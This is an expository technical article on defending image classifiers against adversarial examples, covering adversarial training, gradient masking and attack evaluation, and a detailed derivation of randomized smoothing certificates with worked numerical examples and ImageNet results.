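# Randomized smoothing, adversarial purification and distillation as alternatives to adversarial training

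## What adversarial training does and what an alternative must provide

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Modern classifiers are accurate on ordinary pictures but easily fooled by *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known case, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, though a person still sees a panda. The change can also be visible, like a few stickers on a stop sign. An adversarial example built against one network often fools others trained on the same data, so hiding the network from attackers is weak protection.

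The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which generates adversarial examples against the network while it learns and trains it to label them correctly. This works better than almost anything else tried, but it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so researchers have pursued alternatives. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, purification cleans the input with a generative model before classifying it, and distillation trains a network on the outputs of another network. Whether any of them can replace adversarial training depends on what adversarial training achieves and on how we can tell whether a classifier is robust.

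### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies the attacks it covers, which is called the *threat model*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A *white-box* attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. The paper recommends that defenders assume the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. Defenders may still keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh at each prediction, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. This exception matters here because smoothing and many purifiers are random.

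Capability usually means a limit on the size of the change. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the two common measures are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit is $\varepsilon$. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate that, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 brightness levels to one pixel, or of 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so changing all of them by 8 levels produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. A robustness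 figure in one norm therefore cannot be compared with a figure in the other without a conversion like this.

Neither norm describes real attackers very well, since an attacker who uses a sticker, for example, doesn't have to keep the change within ε. Carlini and colleagues concede this but still defend the norms, arguing that a classifier that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

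### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true label. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change to the picture that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the worst-case loss on a picture really were small, no allowed attack on it could succeed.

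Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss here:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8 brightness levels, seven steps, and a step size α of 2 levels. Each round of training starts by moving every picture in a batch to a random point within 8 levels of the original. The attack then takes seven steps with the network's weights frozen. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It moves every value 2 levels in that direction, then clips any value that is more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit (this is the projection $\Pi$). After the seventh step,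 training updates the weights using the altered pictures and their true labels. The attacks on the next batch are computed against the updated network.

The repeated steps are necessary. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, the network overfitted to the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD at this budget.

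The adversarially trained network reached 87.3% *clean accuracy*, which is accuracy on unmodified test inputs. Its *robust accuracy*, which is accuracy on inputs modified by a stated attack, was 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. An undefended network's accuracy falls to or near zero under the same sort of attack, so 45.8% was a large gain, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked inputs.

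Each of the seven PGD steps takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more pair, so training requires about eight times as much computation as usual. The network also has to be bigger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted one fixed class for every input, although the same networks learned well from ordinary images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this need for extra capacity increases the relative amount of computation further. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about eight percentage points, from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training.

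The protection also depends on the kinds of changes used in training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. Some protection does carry over, since Mądry and colleagues found that their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept much of its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists poor scaling with model size, no transfer across threat models and lost clean accuracy as the method's faults, but grants that it remains empirically robust.

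### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack such as PGD searches for adversarial examples within a perturbation budget. If it finds none, either none exist or the search missed them, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can lower it.

The search most often fails because of *gradient masking*, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. A non-differentiable operation, such as rounding pixel values, leaves no usable gradient. Randomness makes any single gradient unrepresentative. A long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. A purifier that cleans an image over many random steps risks both of the last two problems. To handle randomness, the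 attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). To handle a non-differentiable component, the attacker runs it normally but uses a smooth approximation, often the identity function, when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

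Masking can also happen by accident. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks as the network's probability for the true class approaches 1, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying a network's raw class scores by a large constant therefore leaves every decision unchanged but gives PGD no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on its cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under a mixed set of attacks.

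Some signs can reveal gradient masking. For instance, black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient search missed, or a larger perturbation budget may not make attacks succeed more often. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not cover every case. Others later treated the list as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake, particularly for defences that inject noise.

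*AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein's mixed set of attacks, is now a standard test. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the scores; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary; and Square Attack, a random search without gradients. A model fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 published deterministic models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One model's robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the full ensemble. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and this kind of stability is the main reason to trust adversarial training.

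AutoAttack is a limited test of the alternatives. Its attacks are fixed in advance, and Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test for new defences. For random classifiers, they modified it by averaging 20 gradients per step and dropping the FAB attack, because a point right on a decision boundary does not stay misclassified under fresh noise. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

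Besides AutoAttack, a new defence needs to be tested with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with full knowledge of that defence, though even this test is not conclusive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known tools to get past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had already run adaptive evaluations on nearly all of them. Those researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If so, an empirical robustness figure depends partly on who tried to break the defence and how hard they tried.

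### Proof instead of attack

Cohen and colleagues distinguish *empirical* defences, which seem robust to the attacks people have tried, from *certified* defences, which come with a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated radius alters the classifier's answer. That answer can still be wrong, so the useful figure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee at the stated radius.

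Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, and accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. Occasionally the two are close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves less than one point of uncertainty. On harder data the gap is wide. At an ℓ2 radius of 3 on ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certify 12% of test images, while an adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 28.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. These figures come from different networks, and only the 12% is guaranteed against every attack within the radius. A stronger attack could lower the 28.3%. The guarantee covers only one norm and the particular inputs for which someone computed it.

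### Where the alternatives act

Randomized smoothing works at prediction time. An ordinary network, the *base classifier*, labels many copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise, and the *smoothed classifier* returns the most frequent label. The larger that label's lead over the others, the larger the ℓ2 radius within which it provably cannot change. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier's architecture, but the lead is only large if the network can recognise noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at radius 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* objects that the method requires heavy computation and that certified radii are typically smaller than changes a person could not see.

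Purification uses a generative model that has learned what natural pictures look like to try to remove the adversarial change from an input before an ordinary classifier labels it. PixelDefend, an early version, replaced each picture with a nearby one that its model rated as more probable. PixelDefend reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with the BPDA attack. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Purification by itself carries no guarantee. The exception is *denoised smoothing*, which denoises each noisy copy before the vote and so keeps smoothing's certificate.

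Distillation trains a student network on the output probabilities of a teacher. Once trained, the student needs no more compute per prediction than any other network of its size. *Defensive distillation* retrains a network on its own softened outputs. Mądry and colleagues listed it among the defences whose guarantees nobody understood well, and its apparent robustness turned out to be gradient masking. *Robust distillation* starts from a teacher that is already robust and tries to transfer that robustness to the student. Neither form provides a certificate of robustness.

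Comparing these methods with adversarial training is difficult because some versions of them include it. The robust teacher in distillation is usually an adversarially trained network, some smoothed classifiers have an adversarially trained base, and a purifier can sit in front of an adversarially trained classifier. These combinations are not always better than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier. They also attacked thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but their attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several of the thirteen defences they studied. They explain that if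 the added defence weakens the attack used in training, the network trains on weak examples and never learns to resist strong ones. A hybrid should therefore be compared with its adversarially trained component alone, under an equally strong attack.

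## How to certify a prediction with Gaussian noise

To certify an ordinary network, someone has to prove how it behaves at every point near an input, and in 2019 nobody could do this for networks large enough to handle ImageNet. Randomized smoothing gets around the difficulty by certifying a different classifier, built from the network's answers on noisy pictures. If $f$ is the base classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$ is

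$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. Each pixel value gets its own random number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The definition gives each picture one fixed answer, though finding it takes random sampling. Whoever builds the classifier chooses one σ in advance for all pictures.

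The guarantee depends on how the ℓ2 length of the attacker's change compares with σ, the typical size of the noise in any single direction. The total length of the noise is far larger than σ. An ImageNet picture at 224 × 224 resolution has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √150,528 = 194, while the attacks in question have lengths of 3 or less. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out the attacker's change, but comparing total lengths makes the method look stronger than it is, because the noise spreads over 150,528 directions and the attacker pushes in only one.

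### The theorem

Suppose that $f$ gives the label $c_A$ to a noisy copy of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and gives each other label with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g(x+\delta)=c_A$ for every change δ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. If there are only two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. A label predicted for 84.1% of the noisy copies therefore has a certified radius of σ, and one predicted for 97.7% has a radius of 2σ.

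The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a network with a denoiser in front of it. Raising σ increases the radius for given vote shares, but makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

The certificate is also useful when a deployed system receives a picture that an attacker has already altered. If the alteration was smaller than the radius certified around the received picture, the clean original lies inside that radius, so $g$ gives both pictures the same label.

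### The proof for two classes

For a fixed change $\delta$, let $X=x+\eta$ and $Y=x+\delta+\eta$ be noisy copies of the original and altered pictures. The votes on $X$ show that $f$ returns $c_A$ on $X$ with probability at least $p_A > 1/2$. The proof has to show that $f$ also returns $c_A$ on $Y$ with probability above $1/2$. Since the votes are the only information about $f$, the proof must hold for the worst $f$ that could have produced them.

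The worst classifier is the one whose $c_A$ region has probability $p_A$ under $X$ but as little probability as possible under $Y$. Such a region collects the points $z$ that are least typical of $Y$ relative to $X$, meaning those with the lowest ratio of the two probability densities. For two Gaussians with the same spread, this ratio is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\,\delta^{T}(z-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

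The only part that varies with $z$ is $\delta^T(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. The points with a ratio below some threshold $t$ therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along the direction of δ, the position of $X$ relative to $x$ is normal with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability exactly $p_A$ under $X$, its boundary must sit at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from $x$:

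$$A=\Big\{z:\ \frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\|\delta\|_2}\le\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\Big\}.$$

It remains to check that no other region does worse. Let $S$ be the region where the actual base classifier returns $c_A$. Every point in $S$ but outside $A$ has a ratio above $t$, and every point in $A$ but outside $S$ has a ratio of at most $t$. Hence

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{P}(Y\in S)-\mathbb{P}(Y\in A)&=\mathbb{P}(Y\in S\setminus A)-\mathbb{P}(Y\in A\setminus S)\\&\ge t\,\big[\mathbb{P}(X\in S\setminus A)-\mathbb{P}(X\in A\setminus S)\big]\\&=t\,\big[\mathbb{P}(X\in S)-\mathbb{P}(X\in A)\big]\ \ge\ 0.\end{aligned}$$

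This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, proved in 1933 to find the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Here it means that after the attack, $c_A$ gets at least as many votes from the real classifier as from the half-space classifier.

The half-space classifier's votes are easy to calculate. Along the direction of δ, $Y$ is centred at a distance $\|\delta\|_2$ from $x$, so

$$\mathbb{P}(Y\in A)=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

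This is above one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, that is, when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. That is the certified radius.

With more than two classes, the proof adds a second half-space, $B$, on the far side of $x$ for the rival label. An attack δ can raise the rival's share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The prediction stays the same as long as the top label's lowest possible share is larger than the rival's highest. Solving that inequality for ‖δ‖₂ gives the full formula with both probabilities.

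Φ⁻¹ converts a label's share of the votes into standard deviations above an even split. Moving the picture by a distance $r$ can lower this value by at most $r/\sigma$, so a label that starts at 2 keeps its majority for any distance under 2σ.

### In what sense the radius is exact

No radius larger than $R$ can be certified from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that, whenever $p_A+p_B\le 1$, for every change longer than $R$ there is a base classifier that fits the observed votes but whose smoothed prediction flips under that change. The half-space classifier from the proof is an example. The changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify from the votes therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

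A particular smoothed classifier may keep its prediction well beyond $R$. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing changes no predictions, and the formula returns the exact distance from the picture to the decision boundary, whatever the value of σ. In other cases the radius can be far too small. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the noise has σ = 1, and the base classifier returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and +1 everywhere else. At the input 0, adding noise gives a number in the middle interval 46% of the time, so +1 wins with 54%, and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.54) = 0.1. But +1 wins by even more at every other input, so no attack of any size can change the prediction. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero while the true one is infinite.

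A larger certificate therefore requires more information about $f$. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) derive one by assuming that the base classifier is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output scores change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. They argue that this is reasonable because networks trained on noisy pictures tend to have this property near their inputs. But any such certificate is only as reliable as the value used for the multiple, and computing the multiple exactly for a neural network is NP-hard. Cohen and colleagues' radius is smaller but doesn't require this value.

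### From differential privacy to the exact radius

The first certificates of this kind came from research on privacy. *Differential privacy* is a property of a randomised computation on a database: changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Formally, for two databases $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\mathbb{P}(M(d)\in S)\le e^{\beta}\,\mathbb{P}(M(d')\in S)+\gamma,$$

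where $M$ is the computation and small values of β and γ mean strong privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If a network with added noise satisfies the inequality for every change up to a given length, an attacker can push the top label's average score down only to $(p_A-\gamma)/e^{\beta}$ and a rival's up only to $e^{\beta}p_B+\gamma$. The prediction is safe if the first number is still larger, which gives the condition

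$$p_A>e^{2\beta}p_B+(1+e^{\beta})\gamma.$$

For a fixed amount of noise, longer changes require a larger β or γ. The certified radius is the greatest length at which the condition still holds.

PixelDP, a defence by Lecuyer and colleagues, was the first to certify a network on ImageNet. They added a small noisy autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, in front of a pre-trained network that they left largely unchanged. They certified 60% of test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. The guarantee was small, since this radius allows a single pixel value to change by only about 25 brightness levels.

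*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence between noisy copies of $x$ and of $x+\delta$ is proportional to $\|\delta\|_2^2/\sigma^2$, and running both sets of copies through the same classifier cannot increase it. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence between the two sets of votes at which the most frequent label can change, so a perturbation $\delta$ too small to produce that divergence cannot change the prediction.

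Both arguments are valid, but they rely on general inequalities that don't use everything known about Gaussian noise. The Neyman-Pearson argument finds the worst classifier directly, so its bound is tight. With σ = 1, a top label at 99% and a rival at 1%, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.55, that of Li and colleagues about 1.91, and that of Cohen and colleagues 2.33. The smoothed classifier and the noise are the same in all three cases, so the larger radius comes entirely from the tighter proof.

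The Neyman-Pearson method is still the standard one, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026). It requires a density ratio simple enough to work with, such as the ratio of two Gaussians. Rose and Oprea combine several kinds of randomness, including random subsets of the training data, which makes the ratio too complicated to use directly. They instead bound divergences, including the Rényi divergence, an older approach that is still used where the exact Neyman-Pearson method is impractical.

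### How PREDICT and CERTIFY estimate the votes

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so it must be estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and counting the labels it returns. This estimate has sampling error, which Cohen and colleagues control with two procedures. PREDICT returns only a label, while CERTIFY also returns a radius.

PREDICT runs $f$ on $n$ noisy copies and finds the two most frequent labels, with counts $n_A$ and $n_B$. It then tests whether the two labels could be equally likely by computing the probability that $n_A+n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If this probability is at most α, a small threshold fixed in advance, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, two labels sharing all the votes, and α = 0.001, it returns a label only if the split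 is at least 67 to 33. The probability that PREDICT returns any label other than $g(x)$ is at most α.

CERTIFY needs an estimate of how large the lead is, and usually far more copies:

1. Run $f$ on $n_0$ noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and take the most frequent label as a guess at $g(x)$.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ fresh noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count the number $k$ that receive the guessed label.
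3. From $k$, $n$ and α, calculate a lower confidence bound on the label's true probability, and call it $p_A$.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because a label can get the most votes in the first one partly by luck, so estimating its probability from the same votes would tend to give too high a value. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, since any label other than $g(x)$ has a true probability of at most one half. CERTIFY returns such a label only if the bound in the third step overestimates that probability, and otherwise it abstains.

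The bound in the third step is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it as the lowest probability $p$ for which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would still have probability above α. Smaller values of $p$ are excluded because they would make the observed count too unlikely.

In its last step, CERTIFY sets $p_B=1-p_A$, as if all the remaining votes could go to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues found that this is usually close to the truth, because most of the remaining votes do go to one runner-up. When the votes are scattered, though, CERTIFY certifies less than it could. If the top label has 45% of the votes and no other has more than 10%, then with σ = 0.5 the formula with both probabilities gives a radius of 0.29, while CERTIFY abstains.

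The full formula requires simultaneous bounds on several labels. Delattre and colleagues show that splitting α between two labels, as some earlier work did, is a mistake because the sample determines which label comes second. The safe correction is to divide α by the number of classes, which gives each bound on ImageNet a failure probability of α/1000. To make the correction smaller, Delattre and colleagues use the first sample to sort the unlikely labels into one group, then divide α by the number of groups instead.

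### What the failure probability covers

If $p_A$ is a valid lower bound, the theorem guarantees that no attack within the radius can change the answer of $g$. The failure probability α applies only to the estimate of $p_A$. For any given picture, the probability that CERTIFY returns a label and a radius within which $g$ does not always give that label is at most α. This probability is over the noise drawn during that run. Once the run is over, the certificate is either true or false, and if it is true, no attack within the radius can succeed, however many attempts the attacker makes.

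Setting α = 0.001 limits the chance that a single run of CERTIFY overestimates $p_A$ to 0.1%. It does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds, or that the label is correct with probability 99.9%. Repeating CERTIFY on the same picture until the radius is large enough raises the chance of an overestimate. Voráček makes the same point about adding samples: a user who finds that 100,000 copies were not quite enough cannot add more and recompute the bound without losing the guarantee that α provides. He proposes confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid together after every new sample, so that the user can decide when to stop.

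The certificate covers the ideal classifier $g$, which a deployed system can only approximate with PREDICT. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change $g$'s answer, but can make the vote close enough that PREDICT abstains.

### A worked certificate

Take σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and suppose that 99,000 of the noisy copies receive the guessed label. The Clopper-Pearson bound has no closed formula, as *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) notes, but the normal approximation is close enough to work by hand. It subtracts 3.09 standard errors from the observed share, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations with probability 0.001:

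$$0.99-3.09\sqrt{\frac{0.99\times0.01}{100{,}000}}=0.99-0.00097=0.9890.$$

The exact bound is also 0.9890 to four decimals. Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Using the observed 99% without allowing for chance would have given 1.16, so the confidence bound reduces the radius only slightly here.

If only 60,000 copies agree, the bound is

$$0.6-3.09\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100{,}000}}=0.6-0.0048=0.5952.$$

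Φ⁻¹(0.5952) is 0.241, so the radius is 0.5 × 0.241 = 0.12. A certificate can therefore be nearly useless even when a clear majority of copies agree. With these settings, CERTIFY abstains if fewer than about 50,490 copies agree.

Now suppose that all 100,000 copies agree. The normal approximation fails, since it gives a standard error of zero, but the exact bound is easy to find. A label with true probability $p$ wins every vote with probability $p^n$, so the bound is the value at which $p^n=\alpha$:

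$$p_A=0.001^{1/100{,}000}=0.999931,\qquad R=0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.999931)=0.5\times3.81=1.91.$$

No picture can get a larger radius with these settings, even if $f$ returns the same label for every possible input and the true radius is infinite. More samples raise this maximum slowly, and a million unanimous votes would give a radius of 2.17. The only quick way to certify larger changes is to increase σ.

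Part of the ceiling comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound. Voráček points out that the number of votes is a whole number, so the bound can fail with probability exactly α only for certain values of $p$ and is more cautious than necessary for the rest. When $p$ is above $\alpha^{1/n}$, it never fails. He removes the slack by adding one random number to the calculation and proves that no valid bound can do better. With 100,000 unanimous votes the gain is small: in a typical draw, the radius above would rise from 1.91 to 1.92. With only 100 votes, the original bound never fails when $p$ is above 0.93, so the correction matters more.

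### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks, each on pictures with a different level of noise, and ran CERTIFY on 500 pictures from the ImageNet validation set, using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and α = 0.001. The table gives each classifier's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
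|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceiling on the radius, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5 the certified share drops from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0, although the classifier does not suddenly become fragile. Different classifiers do best at different radii. The one that certifies 12% of pictures at radius 3.0 has a clean accuracy of 44% and certifies 38% at radius 0.5, where the best classifier certifies 49%. The paper's summary table attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, but the ceiling rules that out, and the detailed results show that it came from σ = 1.0.

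These figures are approximate for two reasons. First, each certificate can be false with probability up to 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates among 500 pictures is at most 0.5. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that lowers the 49% to about 48%. Li and colleagues had earlier used a cruder correction, in which they computed 95% confidence intervals and multiplied the resulting accuracy by 0.95. Second, the small test set adds a larger uncertainty. With 500 pictures, the 49% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points as an estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

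In 2019 no other certified defence worked on ImageNet, so Cohen and colleagues compared their method with rivals on smaller images. The strongest rival on CIFAR-10 was a small network that Wong and colleagues had trained for certification, and its guarantees had no chance of error. A smoothed 110-layer network certified more images at every radius. Part of this advantage came from size, because smoothing can use a large network and the rival method could not. But a smoothed network with the rival's small architecture also certified more images at all but the smallest radii.

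## How to obtain a classifier that works under noise

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network, trained only on clean pictures, yields almost no useful certificates. Noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 picture, and such a network does little better than guess on inputs that noisy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for three smoothing methods that use Laplace or uniform noise and certify ℓ1 radii (the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values). At the smallest radius, the three methods certified 10% to 13% of test pictures with ordinary networks (guessing would be right 10% of the time) and 56% to 70% with networks trained on noise.

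A certificate can have a large radius and still be useless. If a network gives every noisy picture the same label, that label gets every vote and CERTIFY returns the largest radius it can, even though the label is right only one time in ten. For this reason, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

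The base classifier has to classify noisy images correctly. It can be trained to do so, or a denoiser can clean up each noisy copy first.

### Training on noisy pictures

Cohen and colleagues used the simplest kind of training. Each time a picture comes up, the trainer adds fresh Gaussian noise, with the same σ that the smoothed classifier will use, and trains the network to return the true label. If $F(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, whose largest entry decides the label $f(x)$, the loss is

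$$L_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(F(x+\eta),\,y)\big].$$

Li and colleagues had instead trained the network to label clean pictures correctly and to give similar answers on noisy ones. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, compared this method with plain noise training on CIFAR-10 by average certified radius, where a misclassified picture counts as zero. At σ = 0.5 the averages were almost equal, at 0.521 for Li and colleagues' method and 0.525 for plain noise training. The base classifier of a smoothed classifier receives only noisy pictures, so there is little point in training it to classify clean ones too.

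Plain noise training optimizes for correct labels, but the radius depends on how close the vote is to unanimous. Three refinements are designed specifically to make the vote more unanimous.

*Consistency regularization*, Jeong and Shin's own method, penalises disagreement between noisy copies of the same picture. The trainer makes two noisy copies, averages the two lists of class probabilities into $\hat F(x)$, and adds a second term to the loss:

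$$L_{\text{noise}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(F(x+\eta),\,\hat F(x))\big].$$

The added term is smallest when the classifier gives the same confident answer for both noisy copies of an input. The term doesn't use the true label, so a large weight λ can do harm. At λ = 40 on MNIST, Jeong and Shin often got a network that had the maximum certified radius on every input but only chance accuracy.

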